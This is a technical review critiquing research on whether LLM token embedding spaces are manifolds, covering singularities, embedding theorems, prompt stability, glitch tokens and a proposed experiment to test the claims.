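Robinson and colleagues check the conditions of Theorem 2 using each model's median local dimension as d. Recomputing the smallest whole number above 2wd/ℓ reproduces their values.

| Model | ℓ | w | d from small radii | Output tokens needed | d from large radii | Output tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 | 14 | 38 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | 11 | 23 |
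| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

GPT-2 and Llemma need more output tokens than their context windows allow if the bounding dimension d is estimated from small radii, but all four models stay within their windows if d is estimated from large radii. Robinson and colleagues conclude that singularities will probably persist in the outputs of Mistral and Pythia, and also in those of GPT-2 and Llemma if the true bounding dimension is lower than the small-radius estimate.

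These results don't depend on the window size, because an m between 2wd/ℓ and w exists exactly when 2d is less than ℓ, that is, when the median dimension is less than half the number of coordinates. GPT-2 fails because 2 × 389 is 778, 10 more than its 768 coordinates. That result is fragile, since Quemy's rerun without the shortest tenth of the embeddings gave a small-radius median of 41, which would require only 110 output tokens.

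The median is also the wrong quantity, because a bounding manifold must contain every token and so its dimension must be at least the highest local dimension in the vocabulary. Using the upper quartiles from small radii, 220 for Mistral and 235 for Pythia, raises the required output to 441 and 471 tokens. Both fit well within the window, but a quarter of the tokens have higher estimates. A single region of dimension 2,048 or more would make either model fail.

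Singular points can force the bounding manifold to have a higher dimension than any piece of the token space. Suppose 1,000 straight strands meet at one token, each at right angles to all the others. Every strand has dimension 1, but a smooth manifold that contains all of them needs a tangent space with 1,000 independent directions at the meeting point. Robinson, Dey and Kushner set d to 28 for Llemma because earlier estimates put every piece of its token space at dimension 14 or less, and they say this bound is probably loose. Doubling the dimension of the pieces is not safe in general, since it would give only 2 for the strands.

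### What remains for a finite vocabulary

If T is instead the actual list of tokens, it has dimension 0. The first condition then becomes m > 0, so one output token is enough for any model. A topological embedding of a finite set is just a one-to-one map, so the conclusion is only that different prompts give different probabilities. That conclusion doesn't involve singular points, because a finite set has none.

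A simpler argument gives the same finite conclusion. GPT-2's probabilities are an analytic function of its parameters, meaning a power series describes them near every setting. If at least one setting gives two particular prompts different probabilities, the settings that give them equal probabilities have zero volume. The context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, so almost every setting distinguishes all the pairs that at least one setting can distinguish. This argument doesn't need a bounding manifold, a long response or any assumption about the geometry of the vocabulary.

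Theorem 2 applies to singularities only if we assume an idealised continuous space behind the tokens. The model never receives an input from between two tokens, so its training does not directly determine what it would do there. Whether that space has a junction depends on how someone has filled the gaps between tokens, and the theorem carries the filled gaps over to the output along with the tokens.

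### Recovering Llemma's tokens from its answers

Robinson, Dey and Kushner tested their embedding theorem on Llemma 7B. Their program clears the context, gives the model a prompt that ends in the token under study, and records a response. It repeats this enough times to estimate the probabilities of the response tokens, then uses those probabilities as new coordinates for the token. The procedure doesn't use the embedding matrix, so in principle it would work on a model whose developer keeps that matrix secret.

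The main run used 30 response tokens and the three highest probabilities at each position, which gives every token 90 coordinates. The theorem requires more than 2 × 28 = 56. Collecting the data for all 32,016 tokens took 13 hours on a laptop, and estimating the local dimensions took another three on a desktop processor. They also tried two versions that recorded a probability for every token in the vocabulary, one across a 30-token response and one for a single response token. Analysing these in full would have taken too much computation, so they compared all three versions on 200 tokens, including 100 chosen because their dimension was known to be below 5.

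All three versions separated the low-dimensional tokens from the rest, with some bias and extra scatter. Across the whole vocabulary, the recovered dimensions were close to the large-radius dimensions of the original embeddings. Robinson, Dey and Kushner attribute the scatter and bias mainly to estimating probabilities from a limited number of repetitions. The estimates lean towards the median of about 10.

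This is reasonable evidence that the arrangement of the embeddings affects the answers. The agreement over the whole vocabulary is less convincing, because most of Llemma's tokens have a dimension near 10 and an estimator biased towards 10 would match them. The low-dimensional tokens are a harder test, which the method broadly passed.

The experiment doesn't show that singularities carry over to the model's output. For the token "}", the curve of neighbour count against radius has corners in the original embedding, which Robinson, Dey and Kushner interpret as boundaries between pieces of different dimension. These corners are not clearly visible in the curve from the model's answers. They could be too small to distinguish from sampling error, or the model could respond in nearly the same way to the tokens involved. Robinson, Dey and Kushner note that their theorem guarantees that shape is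 preserved, but not distance, so the recovered tokens need not have the same neighbours at the same radii. They checked only the dimension and left other features for later work.

The two papers also treat Llemma inconsistently. The experiment uses a bounding dimension of 28, while the table for Theorem 2 allows for 4,096. If 4,096 were correct, 90 coordinates would be far too few for the theorem to apply to the experiment. The figure of 28 is better supported, since the dimensions recovered in the experiment followed the large-radius estimates. The small-radius figure for Llemma would then be irrelevant, as the earlier discussion of its nearly equal distances also suggests.

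### Does more context remove a singularity?

Singular tokens can still produce singularities in the space of token sequences, even if context settles which meaning of a word applies. Lemma 1 of Robinson and colleagues states that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, where Y is any topological space, then Y must also be a manifold. So if the token space T is not a manifold but the space of sequences of length w − 1 is, the space of sequences of length w cannot be. At best, every other window length would be free of singularities.

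Lemma 1 is false for topological manifolds. Its proof treats Y as the quotient of X × Y by a projection and calls the projection a submersion. A submersion is a smooth map between manifolds, so this step relies on the conclusion that Y is a manifold.

The topologist R. H. Bing constructed a counterexample in the 1950s by collapsing infinitely many arcs in three-dimensional space, each to its own point. *Real Analysis, Quantitative Topology, and Geometric Complexity* describes the simplest form of this operation, which turns one compact set into a single point and leaves the rest of space unchanged. Bing's space, called the dogbone space, is not a manifold (*Decomposition spaces and poset-stratified spaces*, 2019), but he proved that its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. *Geometry and quasisymmetric parametrization of Semmes spaces* (2011) calls spaces that become Euclidean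 in this way "manifold factors."

Two later results together give a counterexample to both the lemma and its application to context. J. J. Andrews and M. L. Curtis proved in 1962 that shrinking any single arc in Euclidean space to a point gives a space whose product with a line is Euclidean. K. W. Kwun proved in 1964 that the product of two such spaces is also Euclidean. Some arcs in three-dimensional space are so tangled that shrinking them leaves a space Y that is not a manifold. By Kwun's theorem, Y × Y is six-dimensional Euclidean space. Multiplying by Y again gives five-dimensional Euclidean space times a line times Y, which is nine-dimensional Euclidean space by the theorem of Andrews and Curtis. The same step works for every further factor. If the tokens formed such a space, the space of windows of any fixed length of two or more tokens would be a manifold, so context would remove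 the singularity and longer windows would not bring it back.

These spaces are much stranger than anything one would propose for a vocabulary. If the token space has a junction between pieces of different dimension, the space of token sequences is not a manifold either. On the lollipop, every neighbourhood of the pair with both points at the junction contains pairs with both points on the stick, which vary in two dimensions, and pairs with both points on the sweet, which vary in four. A manifold has the same dimension throughout a small neighbourhood of any point, so the space of pairs is not a manifold. The same argument works for sequences of any length.

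The lemma also becomes true if "manifold" means a smooth manifold inside the embedding space, which is the kind that the tests concern. For a fixed token q, the map from (x₁, x₂, …, x_w) to (x₁, q, …, q) is smooth, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. By a standard theorem in differential topology, the image of such a map from a smooth manifold to itself is a smooth manifold. The image here is a copy of T, so if T is not smooth, Tʷ is not smooth for any w, including every other window length that Robinson and colleagues conceded. This covers junctions, pinch points and cusps.

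The repaired lemma still doesn't answer the original objection. Tʷ is the set of prompts before the transformer processes them, with each prompt's token embeddings listed side by side. When people suggest that context disambiguates "bank", they mean that the later layers combine its embedding with those of "river" or "loan", and Lemma 1 doesn't cover what those layers do.

### Singular and unstable are different properties

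Suppose the tokens lie on two lines that cross, and the model's output is a copy of those lines at a tenth of the size. The output lines still cross, so the singularity persists, as Theorem 2 predicts. But any change in the input causes a change in the output that is only a tenth as large, so the model is very stable at the singular point.

Instability can also occur without a singularity. The function tanh(1000x) is smooth and maps a line to a line segment without merging points, yet moving x from −0.001 to 0.001 moves the output from −0.76 to 0.76, a change about 760 times as large. Stability depends on how steeply the transformer responds to its input. A transformer is a function on the whole embedding space, so its steepness at one token's embedding does not depend on where the other tokens are. Training could in principle make models steeper near irregular tokens, but this would have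 to be measured, because the geometry does not imply it.

Robinson and colleagues make the stronger claim that prompts with irregular tokens will probably give "highly variable outputs with replicated queries". Repeating a query does not move any embedding, so the model computes the same probabilities each time, apart from rounding. The answers vary because of random sampling, and how much they vary depends on how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. A token at a sharp cusp could still have one nearly certain successor.

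A user also cannot make an arbitrarily small change to an embedding. The smallest possible edit replaces one token with another, which is a large step because a token's nearest neighbours in a high-dimensional embedding space are not much closer than the other tokens. Two prompts that mean the same thing may therefore be far apart in the embedding space, even if neither contains an irregular token.

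Researchers could test the proposed mechanism directly, without relying on Theorem 2. They could compute the derivative of the next-token probabilities with respect to each token's embedding, in the same set of sentences, and compare flagged tokens with unflagged ones of similar frequency.

### Trained models are not random choices

A generic property can fail for every object that people use. The irrational numbers are a residual set on the number line, yet every number that a computer stores is rational. The functions that a given transformer design can compute form a similarly thin subset of all smooth functions, because the design has a fixed number of parameters, and a residual set may miss that subset entirely. For example, a one-layer transformer without position information gives the same next-token probabilities regardless of the order of the tokens before the last one. It therefore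 gives different prompts the same output at every setting of its parameters, although a generic smooth function would not.

The models in question use position information, and exact merging is probably rare in them. But training encourages approximate merging of some prompts, because it rewards a model for predicting the same continuation after "grey" as after "gray". A model satisfies Theorem 2 whether the outputs for two such prompts nearly coincide or are far apart. A generic change to a model that merges two prompts may separate their outputs by only a billionth, which no user would notice.

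This matters for singular points because a transformer can remove one from the output only by sending different points to the same place. A continuous one-to-one map on a compact space always preserves the space's topology, so turning the lollipop into a plain sphere would require merging points, for example by shrinking the whole stick to the junction. If the transformer shrinks the stick almost to nothing, the junction still exists mathematically but disappears for practical purposes.

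Robinson, Dey and Kushner note that their proof fixes the measurements first and then covers most transformers, whereas in practice the model comes first and the observer chooses what to measure. They think this difference is unlikely to matter much, since engineers have little reason to choose useless measurements. That is plausible, but there is less reason to expect the model itself to preserve differences between prompts, because ignoring them can be useful.

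### A proposed repair

*TokenBlowUp* (2025) treats the singularities as established, places them around words with several meanings, and accepts that they can make representations unstable. It proposes removing them with monoidal transformations, usually called blow-ups.

A blow-up replaces a singular point with a separate point for each direction through it. For example, the lines y = x and y = −x cross at the origin. If each point gets a third coordinate equal to its slope from the origin, y/x, one line moves to height 1 and the other to height −1, so they no longer meet and the origin becomes two points. For a word with two meanings, this would mean two embeddings instead of one. A blow-up also removes the cusp (t², t³), which appeared earlier as a projection of a smooth curve. The cusp's slope from the origin is t, so the blow-up restores the coordinate that the projection dropped.

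No published work appears to test the method on a trained model, and the author withdrew a newer version of the paper in October 2025. To use it, someone would first have to choose a shape, because blow-ups apply to shapes defined by equations and a vocabulary is a list of points. They would also need to know which tokens are singular, but only seven of the 195 rejections remain after correction for vocabulary size. The model would then have to select which of a word's new points to use in each sentence, and its later layers already perform this disambiguation.

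The crossing lines also show that removing a singularity can make a representation less stable. The points (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.01) are 0.02 apart before the blow-up. Afterwards they are at heights 1 and −1, so they are about 2 apart, a hundred times farther than before. Separating two meanings this way may be useful, but it makes the representation change abruptly where it used to change gradually.

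## Do prompts containing the reported tokens get less stable answers?

No one appears to have published an experiment that answers this question. The nearest evidence comes from studies of arithmetic, reworded prompts and undertrained tokens, which models barely saw in training. None of these studies isolates the flagged tokens. The studies of undertrained tokens show that a single token can make a model's output worse, and they provide a method for testing the flagged ones.

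### How strongly the claim is made

Robinson and colleagues vary in how confidently they claim that flagged tokens make responses less stable. They write in their abstract that the response to a prompt with a flagged token "will likely exhibit less stability" than the response to an equivalent prompt without one. In their results, they write that the model's behaviour near certain tokens "will be highly unstable". On their poster, they say only that irregular tokens "may result in instabilities". In their discussion, they leave the question of how irregular tokens affect the variability of responses to future experiments. This matches their evidence, which includes no model outputs.

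The poster also claims, citing Theorem 2, that fine-tuning does not remove the instabilities. But the theorem assumes a fixed token space, and fine-tuning can change the embeddings, so an irregular token could become regular, or the reverse.

Robinson and colleagues don't define a measure of stability. Their abstract compares two prompts with the same meaning, so the most natural reading is that small rewordings change the answer more when the prompt contains a flagged token. They could also mean that the answer varies more when a user repeats the same prompt. That variation depends on how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities, as the previous section explained.

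They also cite prompt sensitivity as a sign that some tokens have unusual neighbourhoods, and later suggest that the grammatical role of tokens is "likely a root cause" of some of that sensitivity. The same observations can't support both claims unless someone shows that the sensitivity is concentrated at the flagged tokens.

### Dimension, curvature and "generative fluency"

The abstract of *The structure of the token space for large language models* reports that dimension and curvature correlate with the models' generative fluency. Robinson, Dey and Sweet give no measure of fluency and no correlation coefficient. Their evidence is a contrast between tokens with and without digits, and the observation that GPT-2 reasons poorly about numbers. They argue that a transformer sends nearby tokens to nearby outputs because it is continuous, so GPT-2 will treat its tightly grouped number tokens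 as interchangeable.

Continuity doesn't imply this, because a continuous function can be very steep, as the previous section showed. A model can learn to respond very differently to "354" and "355" even if their embeddings are very close.

In a companion paper, *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 and Llemma 7B more than 160,000 mathematical questions of varying difficulty. Llemma answered five times as many correctly as GPT-2. The paper doesn't report either model's accuracy, so the scores could have been 1 and 5 per cent or 15 and 75 per cent.

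The number of questions is large, but the comparison involves only two models, which differ in many ways. Llemma has about 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its developers optimised it for mathematics. GPT-2 can represent "354" as one token, while Llemma has few tokens with digits and must represent most longer numbers as several tokens. Any of these differences could explain the fivefold gap, even if the shape of the embeddings has no effect.

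The result also fits poorly with the later claim about irregular tokens. If GPT-2's number tokens form a manifold, as Robinson, Dey and Sweet suggest, then the tokens GPT-2 handles badly have smooth surroundings. They also argue that strongly negative curvature makes a model's output more uncertain, but GPT-2's number tokens are much flatter than its other tokens.

Another explanation from Dey and colleagues is that mathematical questions require the model to move between the number tokens and the rest of the vocabulary. This is closer to the later claim, because it places the difficulty at a boundary between pieces of different dimension. Testing this explanation would require asking the same model questions that cross the boundary and similar questions that don't. The flagged tokens don't help with arithmetic, since none of GPT-2's 68 contains a digit.

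### What studies of reworded prompts have found

Language models often give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists a 2023 paper by Melanie Sclar and colleagues among those that found large differences in performance after changes to a prompt's format or wording. According to *Promptception* (2025), He and colleagues found in 2024 that formatting alone could change performance by up to 40 per cent, and Cao and colleagues found differences of up to 45 per cent between equivalent prompts for some models. For medical models, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026) cites a range of 8 to 50 per cent for changes in phrasing and 5 to 18 per cent for changes in the order of information. Most of these figures are maximums, so a typical rewording probably matters less.

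Flagged tokens are unlikely to cause much of this. Formatting changes mostly affect punctuation, spaces and line breaks, while all of GPT-2's flagged tokens consist of letters. The flagged tokens are also rare, and they include none of the very common tokens that make up much of any prompt, such as "the" and the comma.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for the words that make prompts stable. They took 12,000 instructions and used one model to write ten variants of each. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100. They then compared the wording of instructions that had high, steady grades with that of the others.

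The stable instructions contained more technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". When a program added wording of this kind to coding prompts, the variation in grades fell by 40.7 per cent, probably because a precise prompt leaves less room for interpretation. Xie and colleagues did not examine the embedding matrix, and none of their example words appears on any of the four lists of flagged tokens.

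The data can't show that a single token changed an answer, because each variant changes many words at once. Some variants also add irrelevant background, deliberate ambiguity or typing errors, so part of the variation in answers is a reasonable response to a different prompt. The reported relationship between an instruction's average grade and the spread of its grades is strong (R² = 0.70), but part of it is built into the measure, because one failed answer among eleven both lowers the average and increases the spread.

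Other studies have the same limitation. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) reworded prompts from ten kinds of task, checked that the meaning stayed close, and attributed the changes in output to tokenization. But some of the rewordings changed the sentence structure or tone, which replaces many tokens at once.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites findings that prompts tend to be more stable when the model is more confident in the tokens it generates, which a researcher can measure without analysing the geometry of the embeddings. It also cites findings that even strong models do much worse on the least favourable wording of a prompt, and that this wording is often hard to predict. If a short list of tokens caused most of these failures, the list should predict the worst wordings. Anyone with an open model and a set of equivalent prompts could check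 this.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives a more mathematical account using a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in a function's output as its derivative times the change in its input. Two equivalent prompts therefore get different answers if the model represents them very differently or, as in the previous section, if its output is very sensitive to the difference.

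### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model produce output inconsistent with its input, such as failing to repeat the token on request. Many glitch tokens are the rare, barely trained ones mentioned earlier. In an example from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model describes a library of icons when the prompt contains "fort awesome". Removing the space gives the glitch token "fortawesome", and the model instead describes a game about building forts.

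On their poster, Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregular tokens may explain glitch tokens. The two groups could overlap, because glitch tokens have unusual positions in the embedding space. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) studied 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models and built GlitchHunter, a detector that searches for clusters of embeddings. According to *GlitchProber* (2024), most earlier detectors relied on features such as word frequency and word vectors.

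But the manifold test might not flag the glitch tokens themselves. An ordinary word near a cluster of glitch tokens could fail because its neighbour count jumps when the search radius reaches the cluster, while the tokens inside the cluster pass. Glitch tokens can also have regular surroundings. Developers usually start training from random embeddings, which form an evenly scattered cloud, and a token that stays near its starting point can malfunction because the model never learned to use it.

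Tang and colleagues tested behaviour directly by asking each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They labelled a token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B (17 per cent of its vocabulary) and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B (12 per cent). These shares are about a hundred times the share of tokens that the manifold test flags, so if GPT-2 has a similar share of glitch tokens, irregular tokens could account for at most about 1 per cent of them. This definition of a glitch is broad, since language models often miscount the letters in ordinary words.

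No one appears to have compared the lists of flagged tokens with lists of glitch tokens. GPT-2's best-known glitch token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is not among its 68 flagged tokens. A full comparison would be easy, but its meaning would depend on the definition:

- The Magikarp tool, mentioned earlier, confirmed 97 glitch tokens in GPT-2. Random lists of 68 and 97 tokens would share about 0.13 on average, so even two shared tokens would be good evidence of a connection.
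- If 17 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary failed the three tasks, as in Llama, about 12 of the 68 flagged tokens would fail by chance. An overlap of about 20 would be needed to show a connection.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85 per cent of the glitch tokens on average across ten models. In natural text that contained glitch tokens, the models' prediction error per byte fell by 8.4 per cent, and the text after the glitch token became 3.8 per cent more predictable. Because the text did not change, the improvement must come from the change of tokens. This is good evidence that a single token can affect what a model does next, although these results measure the quality of predictions, not their stability.

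Odd tokens don't always make outputs more variable. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes "sticky" tokens in text embedding models, which turn whole sentences into vectors for comparison. The researchers added an odd token, such as "lucrarea", several times to one sentence in each pair of Wikipedia sentences. Each pair's similarity score moved towards the middle of the usual range, whether it started high or low, so the scores became more alike.

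### An experiment that would test the claim

To test the abstract's claim that prompts containing flagged words get less stable answers, each prompt needs its own set of small rewordings to measure how much its answer changes. Replacing a flagged word with an unflagged synonym and comparing the two answers gives only one number for the pair, which can't show which prompt is less stable.

For GPT-2, a researcher could proceed as follows:

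1. For each flagged token, choose three unflagged tokens that are as close as possible in meaning, frequency and vector length. For "reckless", these might include "careless".
2. Write 20 short prompts that make sense with any of the four words.
3. Write ten rewordings of each prompt that keep its meaning and leave the tested word alone, for example by changing "film" to "movie".
4. Record the model's next-token probabilities for every version, and calculate the share of probability that moves when the prompt changes. If "yes" falls from 90 to 80 per cent and "no" rises from 10 to 20, the share is 10 per cent.
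5. Average the results for each word, then test whether the flagged words have higher averages than their controls.

This takes about 60,000 prompts, fewer than half as many as Xie and colleagues used, and a small model like GPT-2 could process them quickly on one graphics card.

The matching matters because rare words may make answers less stable for reasons unrelated to geometry, and short embedding vectors distort the neighbour counts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a suitable procedure for a different question about a small Pythia model. It matches tokens on frequency, number of characters, vector length, leading space and type, such as lowercase word, digit or punctuation, and gets p-values by comparing the real result with 20 random control sets. Here, shuffling the "flagged" labels among each word and its controls 999 times would allow p-values as low as 0.001.

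Frequency is easiest to match for Pythia, because EleutherAI published its training text. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training text, so a researcher would have to estimate frequencies from similar web pages. Names and word fragments are harder to match on meaning, because "Vladimir" has no synonym and a fragment such as "uddled" has to appear inside a whole word such as "huddled".

The experiment could miss a real effect if most flagged tokens are false rejections. Suppose stability varies between ordinary words with standard deviation σ. With 68 flagged tokens and three controls each, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.4σ. Using all 195 flagged tokens from the four models would lower the detectable difference to about 0.23σ. But if only 30 of the 195 are truly irregular, and each is less stable by σ, the average difference would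 be 0.15σ. Testing only the seven tokens that survive correction for vocabulary size would avoid this dilution, but the experiment could then detect only differences of about 1.2σ or more.

One way around this is to check across the whole vocabulary whether stability falls steadily as the p-value gets smaller, since the program calculates a p-value for every token. Another is to compare Llemma and Mistral, which share a vocabulary but whose lists have no readable token in common. The researcher could run both models on the same prompts, some with words from Llemma's list, such as "victory" and "slightly", and others with words from Mistral's, such as "monitor" and "poured". If the claim is right, each model should be less stable on the words from its own list. Differences in meaning or difficulty between the two sets of words would largely cancel out, because both models get the same prompts.

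The repair method from *GlitchPatch* would test the cause more directly. The researcher would keep the text the same but feed the model a flagged word as smaller tokens, such as "laugh" and "able" in place of "laughable". The matched controls need the same treatment, because splitting a word can cause errors by itself. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules that build glitch tokens, the tokenizer also had to split some normal tokens, and 10 per cent of Llama's normal tokens and 6 per cent of Qwen's began to fail at least one task. If the flagged token makes the answers unstable, splitting it should improve stability more than splitting its controls does.
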